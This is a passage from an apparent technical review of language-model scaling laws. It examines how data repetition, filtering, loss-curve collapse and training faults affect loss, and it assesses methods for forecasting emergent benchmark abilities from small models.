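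The harm from repeated text depends on how many times it is repeated, even when its share of training stays fixed. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept that share at 10% and varied the number of repeats. A moderate number did the most damage, about 155 for their largest model, which had 344 million parameters. Repeating a larger pool of text fewer times, or a tiny pool many more times, generally did less damage. Using a single-pass scaling law fitted to six runs, they estimate that the most damaging number of repeats wasted a third of the largest model's compute, although 90% of its training text was fresh.

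Chai and Xiong found that the order of the text had a much larger effect. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same model, text and number of passes. Splitting the repeated text into different tokens each time lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes, but raised it when there were four passes or fewer.

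Researchers disagree about which subjects tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text within a larger web mixture. The best number of repeats was higher for subjects with a lower loss (a correlation of −0.94) and barely changed with the amount of unique text over a fourfold range. The correlation comes from only four subjects, so some other difference between them could explain it. Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time and found nearly the reverse, with repetition doing more harm when the text was predictable, as code is. In any case, the number of passes at which overfitting begins is a poor measure of how much text is missing.

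### Text quality

Filtering the training text can change the whole scaling curve. Ardalani and colleagues built 23 versions of a web collection by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting documents with a language model. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens from these versions, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version.

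Both the coefficients and the exponents changed. After the first filter, the data coefficient was 1,537 and the data exponent was 0.23. After further filtering removed offensive pages, garbled text and exact duplicates, they were 157 and 0.16. Ten times as much text would cut the data term by 41% in the first case and 31% in the second. The curves for different versions of the text often crossed, so the best version for a small run was not always the best for a large one.

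If a developer improves the data filter between the small runs and the large one, the large run will depart from the fitted curve even if the model is no closer to a new ability. Duplicates are unplanned repetition, so a developer who counts them as unique text will overestimate U and may also find a departure after a single pass over the data.

It is less certain that the true exponents changed as much as the fitted ones. The fitted floors for five of the filtered versions ranged from 0.05 to 0.50, and an error in the floor distorts the exponent. Coefficients and exponents also rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for the data term. Ardalani and colleagues see this as a real trade-off, but a poorly determined fit would produce the same pattern, because a higher exponent can offset a higher coefficient.

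The differences between the main filters were consistent across 21 kinds of test text, which is evidence for a real effect. But all those results came from the same trained models, so the tests are not independent. Rankings of all 14 filtered versions by data exponent agreed only weakly between kinds of test text, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the versions with rewritten text.

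The largest reported effects are extrapolations. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, the fits imply that the best number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between filters, but training the largest model in the study on the largest dataset would take only about 1/4,000 of that compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei compared equally good fits that disagreed widely after a much shorter extrapolation.

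### Missing data or a different recipe

A positive departure is evidence of missing data if it shrinks when the developer adds unique text and keeps everything else the same, including the total number of tokens and the source of the text. Weight decay, data order and tokenization, by contrast, change the loss while the text stays the same. Changing the filter alters both the amount and the kind of text, so a developer has to compare equal amounts of text from each filter before attributing a change in loss to quality.

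These experiments show no comparable link between missing data and negative departures, where the loss falls below the repetition law's prediction. Such a departure could come from better regularization, cleaner text or a curve fitted to a different setup. Yet negative departures had seemed to support the conjecture best.

Training on half the text is a practical test, but it requires a second full run. A smaller model may be a reasonable substitute. If the gap depends only on z, as Chai and Xiong found for models with up to 361 million parameters, a model one-tenth the size, trained for the same number of passes on one-tenth of the text, should have about the same gap in bits per byte.

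## Loss curves of real model families: false alarms and missed changes

Researchers can use a small training run as a reference for a larger one that is still in progress. Those who compared loss curves this way found many departures, which they mostly traced to training settings and in one case to a software fault. None of them showed that a departure came before a capability gain. A preprint on the Pythia models claims that the models' abilities changed without a visible change in the loss, but its evidence is weak.

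### How loss curves collapse

Loss curves from models of different sizes cover different numbers of tokens and end at different losses. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the curves nearly coincide after a simple rescaling:

1. Train each model on the number of tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute used.
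2. Subtract the estimated loss floor, L₀, from every point on the curve.
3. Divide the result by the same run's final loss above the floor, so that every curve ends at 1.
4. Replace the number of tokens on the horizontal axis with x, the fraction of the run completed.

The rescaled loss is therefore

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Suppose that a small model's loss is 1.8 nats above the floor halfway through training and 1.5 at the end, while a larger model's goes from 1.2 to 1.0. Dividing each halfway value by the final one gives a rescaled loss of 1.2 for both models, so their curves coincide at that point. This alignment is called collapse.

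To measure how close the alignment is, Qiu and colleagues compare two quantities at each point in training:

- The collapse deviation, Δ(x), is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) across all model sizes and random seeds, divided by its mean.
- The relative seed noise, σ(x), is the standard deviation of L(x) − L₀ across seeds at one model size, divided by its mean.

With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ, so differences between model sizes added little to the differences between seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ was smaller than σ for up to the last half of training, because a run with an unusually high loss late in training usually ends with one too, and dividing by the run's own final loss cancels much of the noise. If the noise is equally large at both points and has a correlation of ρ between them, Δ is √(2(1 − ρ)) times σ. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce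 the noise by 55%, so an experimenter would need only a fifth as many runs to detect a given departure.

But because every rescaled curve ends at 1, the method cannot detect whether a model's final loss is better or worse than a scaling law predicts. If a model's loss were 5% closer to the floor throughout training, its rescaled curve would be the same. Collapse shows whether progress within a run comes unusually early or late, whereas the conjecture is about finished runs on different amounts of data.

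Collapse is also very sensitive to training settings. Under the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, choosing the best number of tokens for each model keeps the size term and the data term in a fixed ratio, so model size cancels out of the rescaled curve. Qiu and colleagues disturbed this ratio by increasing the number of tokens too quickly with model size, with an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.02. The rescaled curves of the larger models shifted downward. Such a shift is the sign that best supports the conjecture, but here the only cause was longer training. In another test, they used one learning rate for every model width. This disrupted the collapse even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical to those of correctly tuned models.

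Their transformers had only about 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict chess moves or small generated images. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse for six larger-scale image generators, where differences between model sizes were no larger than seed noise after the first 15% of training.

### Language models that do and do not align

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (*Scaling with Collapse*, 2025) tested the method on Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters that they trained at the chip company Cerebras. The loss curves aligned when every model size had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimizer timescale.

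The timescale measures how long each update continues to affect the parameters. AdamW, the optimizer they used, applies weight decay at every step, which gradually erases earlier updates. As a fraction of the whole run, the timescale is

τ = B / (η λ D)

where B is the number of tokens processed per step, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and D is the total number of training tokens. If τ is 0.1 and the learning rate is constant, an update shrinks to about 37% of its original size over the next tenth of the run.

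In Meta's Llama-2 family, tokens per parameter and the timescale both varied between models, and the curves did not align. Someone looking for departures would have found them throughout the family. A simplified formula from Bergsma and colleagues, which assumes a constant learning rate, illustrates how large this effect can be. A quarter of the way through training, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has a loss above the floor 31% higher than its final value, compared with 19% higher for a model trained on 234. The second curve lies well below the first because the model trains for longer relative to its size.

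How to rescale the curves is partly a matter of choice. Qiu and colleagues aligned them best by subtracting the loss floor, while Bergsma and colleagues did so by dividing the whole loss by its final value, and left the reason for the difference to future work. Bergsma and colleagues also tested only AdamW and a single pass over the data, so a matched curve from that setting is not a safe reference for training on repeated text.

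### A fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run

The best example of early warning comes from a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters, which was to train on 424 billion tokens. Its loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, and Bergsma and colleagues had to smooth the curve to see the rise clearly. When they compared the run with a 500-million-parameter model trained at the same number of tokens per parameter, they found the curves had begun to diverge about 60% of the way through training.

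The residuals therefore showed the problem about 127 billion tokens before the loss did, and the reference run used only roughly one-thirteenth of the compute. But Bergsma and colleagues seem to have dated the divergence after noticing the late rise, so 127 billion tokens is the lead they could have had with continuous monitoring.

The timing helped them find the cause, because the divergence at 60% of training coincided with a restart on a different allocation of hardware. A problem near the end of training might have come from redundant text instead. They varied the batch size and traced the divergence to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the data in portions of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from before the divergence, and the new curve followed the reference closely.

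The departure disappeared when its cause was removed, which is strong evidence that the residuals reflected a real fault. But a single case can't show how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Monitoring an unfinished run also requires estimating its final loss. Bergsma and colleagues chose the value that best aligned the run's loss curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training. A departure that developed during that interval would distort the alignment, which could then partly hide the departure.

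Another departure in the same family looked more like one that would forecast capability gains under the conjecture. Late in training at 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training losses fell further than expected. But their losses on held-out text stayed in line with projections, so the extra improvement was specific to the training text and did not reflect a general improvement in prediction. Duplicated passages could produce this pattern, although Bergsma and colleagues did not establish the cause.

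Small departures also appeared early in training at 20 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues attribute them to warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Warmup lasted 375 million tokens, about 7% of the smallest model's run and 0.5% of the largest model's.

### A change of slope in every model

A change of slope is a less useful signal if it is common, and Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found one early in the training of every language model they measured. The loss fell quickly at first, then abruptly began to fall more slowly, which they call loss deceleration. They located the change by fitting Caballero and colleagues' broken power law, with one break, to the loss over training steps.

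The table gives their measurements for five of the eight models. The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column is calculated from the slope after the break.

| Model | Step at the break | Loss at the break | Slope after the break | Fall in loss from ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 2.9% |
| 144 million parameters | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 5.2% |
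| 472 million parameters | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 7.7% |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 7.5% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 11.5% |

The break came between steps 3,700 and 6,000 in every model, across a 500-fold range of sizes. A curve fitted to the first few thousand steps would therefore show a positive departure in all of them, whatever abilities they later acquired. A break is informative only if it differs from the usual one, for example if it comes at an unusual step or the loss begins to fall faster. Even an unusual step may have an ordinary explanation. Mircea and colleagues attribute the later break in the larger OLMo model to its warmup, which lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

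Some early changes in the loss do accompany a new mechanism, as when a model forms induction heads, which let it continue patterns from earlier in the text. Loss deceleration seems to have a more general cause. Mircea and colleagues attribute it to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves the predictions of some tokens makes others worse. They measure the cancellation as

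D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the absolute changes in loss

where the sums are over individual tokens. D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. During deceleration it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes the average loss improve ten times more slowly. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which accounts for a further factor of only 1.5.

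Each value of D compares the model at one step with the model at twice that step, so a value from just before the break already reflects training after it. The rise in D just before the break therefore doesn't show that D forecast the slowdown.

### Changes that the loss could miss

After the average loss began to fall more slowly, the loss on a typical token changed by about 0.5 nats between measurements, while the average changed by only 0.025. A model's abilities could therefore change considerably while its loss curve stayed smooth.

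Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims to have found a change in the Pythia models that does not appear in their loss. He fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of the eight models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and obtained an R² of 0.9994. He then calculated what he calls the coupling, which is the change in TruthfulQA score divided by the change in HellaSwag score between neighboring model sizes. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. According to Amin, the coupling is negative in small models and becomes positive at about 3.5 billion parameters.

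The good fit does not rule out a signal in the loss. An R² of 0.9994 means the typical residual is about 2.4% of the standard deviation in loss between models. If that standard deviation were 0.3 nats, the typical residual would be about 0.007 nats, more than twice the seed noise in the earlier worked example. A skill that lowered the average loss by 0.001 nats could easily go unnoticed. The fit also had three adjustable constants and only eight points.

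The evidence for the transition has larger problems. Amin reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two benchmarks, but he sometimes says it covers all eight models and sometimes says it holds below the threshold of 3.5 billion parameters, where there are only six Pythia models. His p-value of 0.00004 comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the scores to see how often chance produces a correlation as strong. Six scores have only 720 possible orders, so the p-value could not be below about 0.001. The test must have used all eight models, so the negative correlation extends across the supposed threshold. A straight, falling line explains 98% of the variance in the TruthfulQA scores, which leaves little room for them to start rising.

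The threshold is also poorly determined, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, the upper end of which exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model. The 1-billion-parameter model is below this interval, yet Amin treats it as lying at the transition when he looks for the transition's cause inside the networks. The coupling is a ratio of two noisy differences. If each TruthfulQA score is uncertain by 1 percentage point and HellaSwag rises by 5 points, the coupling has a standard error of about 0.28, yet Amin classifies anything above 0.1 as positive and anything below −0.1 as negative.

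Amin's broader sample of 63 models from 16 families gives some support to earlier reports by other researchers that truthfulness can fall and then rise with model size. But the estimated threshold varies from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families in his table have none. Amin cites OLMo, whose TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% between 1 and 7 billion parameters, as independent confirmation of his boundary. OLMo's scores aren't independent, because he had used them to calibrate that boundary.

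Amin also found that the negative correlations became positive when he divided both scores by the model's width. He acknowledges that this can create a false correlation, since even two constant scores would correlate perfectly after division by the same growing number.

The main limitation for the conjecture is that Amin varied model size, while every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is 25 tokens per parameter for the largest model and more than 4,000 for the smallest, so none was short of data by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. If the coupling changed with dataset size while the loss stayed on its curve, a forecaster could see the change directly in the benchmark scores but would miss it by relying on the loss.

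### Ordinary causes of a departure

Someone could easily mistake the effects of the learning rate for signs of a coming gain. The learning rate of Daedalus-150M, a small language model, stayed at its peak from about step 20,000 to step 68,461. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) reports that the loss barely moved during this period and that an observer thought training had stalled, although nearly all the remaining improvement was due to come when the learning rate fell. Under the conjecture, a hidden ability would also produce a long plateau followed by rapid progress, but here that pattern was a planned result of the learning rate schedule.

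The other case is visible only when models of different sizes are compared. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes an optimizer that, with a learning rate chosen on small models, was briefly competitive at intermediate scales. Without a suitable adjustment for scale, its compute efficiency fell to 0.70 times the baseline's at large scale. The growing positive departure would have been hard to predict from small runs.

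The table lists the main causes and a check for each. For comparison, the last row describes what a skill should look like as it forms. A departure that passes the other checks still needs a test on a task named in advance.

| Cause | Sign and shape | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Seed noise | Either sign, with no consistent pattern | Repeat the run with other seeds |
| Wrong loss floor | Either sign, growing with distance from the fitted runs | Refit with every plausible floor |
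| Numerical fault | Positive in the Celerity run, starting partway through | Fix the suspected fault and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| Learning rate scaled badly | Positive, growing with model size | Retune the learning rate at a larger size |
| Learning-rate schedule | Positive during a plateau, closing as the rate falls | Compare finished runs |
| Unmatched tokens per parameter or optimizer timescale | Either sign, with a different curve shape during the run | Train a small reference model with matched settings |
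| Loss deceleration | Positive relative to a curve fitted to the earliest steps | See whether other model sizes slow down at a similar step |
| Memorized or duplicated training text | Negative on training text, often late in the run | Measure the loss on held-out text with no duplicates |
| Repeated data | Usually positive, growing with the number of passes | Replace repeats with fresh text, keeping total tokens the same |
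| Different text or filtering | Either sign, as an offset or a change of slope | Refit the small runs on the new text |
| A skill that is forming | Negative, concentrated on tokens that depend on the skill | Measure those tokens separately, on held-out text and with several seeds |

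## Benchmark scores against scale

A single skill affects average loss so little that a forecaster may do better to track the score on the task itself. Under the conjecture, a departure from a curve fitted to the scores of smaller or less trained models would then be a sign of a coming gain. Most benchmark scores don't follow a curve closely enough for this to work. Researchers have predicted some gains before ordinary scores moved, but they used more sensitive measurements, and they mostly compared model sizes or stages of one training run, not dataset sizes.

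### How often scores follow a curve

Forecasters often plot a task score against the model's loss on held-out text, because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to score about the same. In the simplest case the points fit

score = a exp(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common this is. They reanalyzed results from 2024 by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into six categories:

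- Predictable: the score follows a simple curve like the one above.
- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with wide scatter.
- Trendless: the score has no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. This figure is rough, because it comes from one set of models and Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cutoff for a close fit. But if about six tasks in ten don't follow the standard curve, a departure from it is weak evidence of anything. A forecaster looking for breakthroughs also can't distinguish a breakthrough task from a trendless one until its scores start to rise.

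The curve also depends on the validation text used to measure loss, which must be the same for all models when comparing models trained on different text. When the validation text came from C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, lay on the same curve for HellaSwag. When it was program code in 100 languages, the C4 models seemed to score much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of validation text reversed which training collection looked better. Two researchers with the same models and benchmark scores could therefore disagree about whether there was a departure from the curve.

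Lourie and colleagues also compared the results with 200 checkpoints, or saved intermediate models, from a second project. These had 20 million to 1 billion parameters and came from five training collections. Of the ten tasks common to both projects, they highlight three whose curves differed:

- Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first project and followed a clean curve in the second. The first project had used fewer answer choices.
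- BoolQ scores looked trendless in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.
- MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with different shapes and amounts of noise.

They left another task out of their analysis because one version of the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct. An error like that could also produce a departure from a fitted scaling law.

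### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In the earlier example of ten-token answers, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raised the exact-match score from 11% to 60%. The effect is more misleading when scores are close to zero. The invented example below also uses ten-token answers. Its loss per token halves each time the training data grows tenfold, following a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

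| Training data | Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | −ln(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 10 units | 71% | 3.1% | 3.47 |
| 100 units | 84% | 18% | 1.73 |
| 1,000 units | 92% | 42% | 0.87 |
| 10,000 units | 96% | 65% | 0.43 |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would most likely get none right and score zero. The last column halves at every step, as the loss per token does. Someone who had measured the first two scores accurately could have predicted the other three.

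Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and small test sets, and disappear under a continuous measure. For such tasks, an ordinary fitted curve already forecasts the gain, so a departure from the curve would add nothing to the forecast.

### Jumps under continuous measures

Some jumps in benchmark scores remain when the measure is continuous. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found them on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer.

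In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 public models with a continuous measure of their own. For each question they calculated p, the probability of the correct choice divided by the total probability of all listed choices, and then averaged −(1 − p)² over the questions. The jump remained on MMLU and on a set of arithmetic questions, but performance on Persian-QA, a BIG-Bench task, rose smoothly.

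The jump in arithmetic disappeared when Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct choice, without dividing by the total, and only the jump on MMLU was left. But the raw probability was less closely correlated with accuracy (0.60 on Persian-QA, compared with 0.88 for the original measure). A researcher may therefore be able to find a measure that rises smoothly, but only by measuring something other than the score people care about. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth substitute does not explain why exact match rises suddenly.

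MMLU may be an unusual case. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite evidence that the jump in its scores comes from models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format rather than from learning the 57 subjects.

How a benchmark is scored therefore explains only some of the jumps. Forecasting the rest requires a signal that changes before the score does. Researchers have tried three ways of finding one, two of them in 2024 on models that are now old.

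### Measuring very low success rates

Hu and colleagues kept the ordinary pass-or-fail score but measured it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If r passes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Estimates from so few passes are rough. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate is on average about nine times the true rate if sampling stops at one pass, and about twice the true rate if it stops at two.

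They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. Every model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, so data and model size grew together. If the loss on every answer token falls toward zero as the same power of model size N, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c N^−α)

The logarithm of −ln(success rate) is then linear in the logarithm of N. Hu and colleagues fitted the law to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest model. They did this both for each test as a whole and question by question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest questions. The errors in the table are relative to the measured rate. HumanEval tests whether models can write short programs, and the other two tests come from BIG-Bench.

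| Test | Training text | Measured success rate | Error, whole test | Error, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize an error of 0.05%, the smallest of eight. The predictions are still good for success rates that an ordinary test would barely detect, but the extrapolation is short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives a success rate far above zero and hides small improvements.

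Hu and colleagues also found departures from their own law. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to learn a deliberately unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five, the success rate grew faster than the law predicts, and the growth accelerated as the models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, so one or two data points were missing. Each task had only 20 questions.

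They show that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the scaling law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits performance on the whole task, so improvement slows. They suggest instead that the model contains two mechanisms, either of which can solve the task, and that the initially worse one improves faster. A formula with two mechanisms fitted better, but it has twice as many constants, and they call their validation superficial.

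An invented example shows how much warning such a departure could give. In it, −ln(success rate) is 10 N^−0.1 for the first mechanism and 40 N^−0.5 for the second, where N is model size as a multiple of the smallest model's size.

| Model size | Success rate of the first mechanism | Increase from the second | Attempts needed for the increase to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.2% | More than 2 billion |
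| 16 | 0.05% | 9% | About 1 million |
| 32 | 0.08% | 100% | About 5,000 |

At a size of 1,000, the model would succeed 29% of the time, whereas a forecaster who knew only the first mechanism would predict 0.7%. The departure is measurable at a size of about 16, when the success rate is still 1 in 2,000. This is an advantage over average loss, because sampling a million answers takes far less compute than the many training runs needed to measure a small change in loss. However, sampling more answers from one model does not reduce the differences between training runs.

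Hu and colleagues did not use the acceleration to forecast anything beyond their largest model. Nor did they vary data on its own.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Wu and Lo looked for changes in performance that a flat average score might hide. For each task, they ranked the questions by how well models had answered them below the level of training compute where overall accuracy jumped, then plotted easy and hard questions separately against compute. On MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell before it rose. These opposing trends roughly canceled until the easy questions improved for the second time, at about the compute where overall accuracy jumped. On one of the six tasks, the timing matched much less closely.

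They think the hard questions contain distractions that a model has to learn to ignore. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to prefer an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and gave the correct answer the lowest probability.

Three other tasks, on which accuracy improved steadily, did not have this pattern. The pattern is a useful warning only if it distinguishes such tasks from the others, and nine tasks are too few to establish that it does.

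Their forecasting method, called Slice-and-Sandwich, fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and a quadratic to the hardest third, using only models below the jump. It averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the coming rise, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic the S-shaped curve also did reasonably well, but it missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo compare the forecasts in plots and do not report an overall error figure.

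Part of the predicted rise comes from the choice of formula, because a quadratic that bends upward has to rise eventually. Wu and Lo chose the types of polynomial knowing that both groups improve after the jump, and they located the jump by eye before deciding which models to leave out. Higher-degree polynomials forecast poorly for both groups, and a cubic fitted to the easy questions was too flat on Persian-QA. Leaving out more of the larger models usually did little harm, even when the fit stopped at 40% of the compute at the jump, but the standard version failed on MMLU with one intermediate cutoff.

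The method also needs a continuous measure that separates easy questions from hard ones and tracks accuracy. On a word-unscrambling task scored by exact match, neither of the two measures tested tracked accuracy closely. The 56 models came from many developers and differed in size, data and training method, so a plot against compute can't isolate the effect of more data.

### Fine-tuning small models

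Fine-tuning means training a finished or partly trained model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in a prompt. Using more fine-tuning examples moves the start earlier still. They describe the score as

score = B + A max(E − L, 0)

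It stays at B until the loss L falls to the emergence point E. With F fine-tuning examples, the emergence point is

E(F) = k (ln F)^α + C

They fine-tuned checkpoints from one run of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together. Reducing F to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. They tested the forecasts on checkpoints of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

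A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point, and the main forecasts for all four tasks met this standard. To measure how far ahead they could forecast emergence, Snell and colleagues removed the more advanced checkpoints until the forecasts failed.

| Task | What it tests | Lead, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 |
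| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

Some of the failed forecasts were far off. On GSM8K, one forecast that narrowly failed came between two that succeeded, and the lead of 3.9 is based on the earlier success. Three of the available GSM8K checkpoints were slightly past the emergence point, though they still scored below 3%.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In a separate forecast for APPS, a harder programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2-type models would begin to succeed 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter version. They convert this to about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, 0.1 nats corresponds to almost a threefold increase in model size. A forecast could therefore fall within the tolerance and still be wrong by about as much as the distance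 it was predicting ahead, although many of the errors were much smaller. No larger Llama 2 model exists to check the APPS forecast against.

Leaving the flat scores from ordinary prompts out of the fit barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts, so nearly all the information came from fine-tuning. A departure in loss would not have helped much either. Even if it brings a model closer to the emergence point, the 0.008 nats in the earlier worked example is less than a tenth of the accepted error.

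In one experiment, Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the same model family, trained on different text collections, and correctly predicted which would reach the emergence point on MMLU first. This suggests that the method could help a developer choose between datasets, but it is a single comparison. Larger models were also already known to succeed on all four main tasks, so the experiments did not test whether the method predicts emergence where none occurs.

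### When success depends on the seed

Forecasts based on one run per size assume that another run would have given much the same score. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. On a counting task, plotting one run per size showed a sudden jump with one seed and an almost straight line with another.

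The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a continuous quantity, so the clusters were not a result of exact-match scoring.

Two of their experiments varied the data. In the first, they took a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

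- With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, some models stayed near zero and the rest reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

With 5% MMLU questions, the loss on the answers formed clusters, while the accuracy scores separated only at 10%. This early change in a task-specific loss is the most encouraging result here for the conjecture, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it as a forecast, and seeing the clusters took 80 runs. The training loss values formed a single smooth peak, so plotting average loss alone would not have revealed the two groups.

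In the second experiment, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. They varied the share of training sentences that support the correct grammatical rule over a simpler one based on word order. At a share of 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, but most individual models had adopted one rule or the other. Even at a share of 100%, some models learned the wrong rule.

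These results complicate the idea of a threshold. Suppose that the probability of learning a skill is 10% with one unit of data, 30% with two, 60% with four and 90% with eight. An experimenter who trains one model at each size sees the first success at one unit 10% of the time, at two units 27%, at four units 38% and at eight units 23%. The apparent threshold can therefore differ by a factor of eight between experimenters who use the same data and method. About a quarter of experimenters would also see a success followed by a failure with more data. This could explain some of the nonmonotonic curves that Lourie and colleagues found, though no one has tested it.

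An unusually good score from one run may therefore be luck, meaning that a repeat would probably fail, but it still shows that a model of that size can learn the skill from that much data. In the addition experiments, the first successes appeared at smaller model sizes than the jump in the most common score. An experimenter could use rare successes as a warning, but if each run has a 10% chance of success, they would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

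### Forecasts from token losses and past scores

A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores without using departures from a fitted scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* introduces NeuNeu, a neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs to forecast benchmark scores. Its inputs are a new run's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model in that run assigns to 256,000 individual words of validation text. From these, it predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

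Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A logistic curve that converts average loss into accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future losses. Those losses already include any departure from the fitted scaling law, so even a perfect forecast of average loss would have predicted scores less accurately than NeuNeu did. Part of the logistic curve's disadvantage came from unfamiliar model families, where its error was about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar models.

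*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also tests which inputs matter by training two simpler versions of the network. The table gives their errors in percentage points. The first error column is an average over nine tasks, and the second is for MMLU.

| Information available | Nine other tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Past scores only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Past scores and average token probability | 2.8 | 2.1 |
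| Past scores and individual token probabilities | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Past scores alone gave most of the improvement over the logistic curve. Adding the average probability made the forecasts worse or left them unchanged, while adding the individual probabilities helped slightly. This is evidence against the conjecture, which depends on information in the average, although a better-designed network might make more use of that information.

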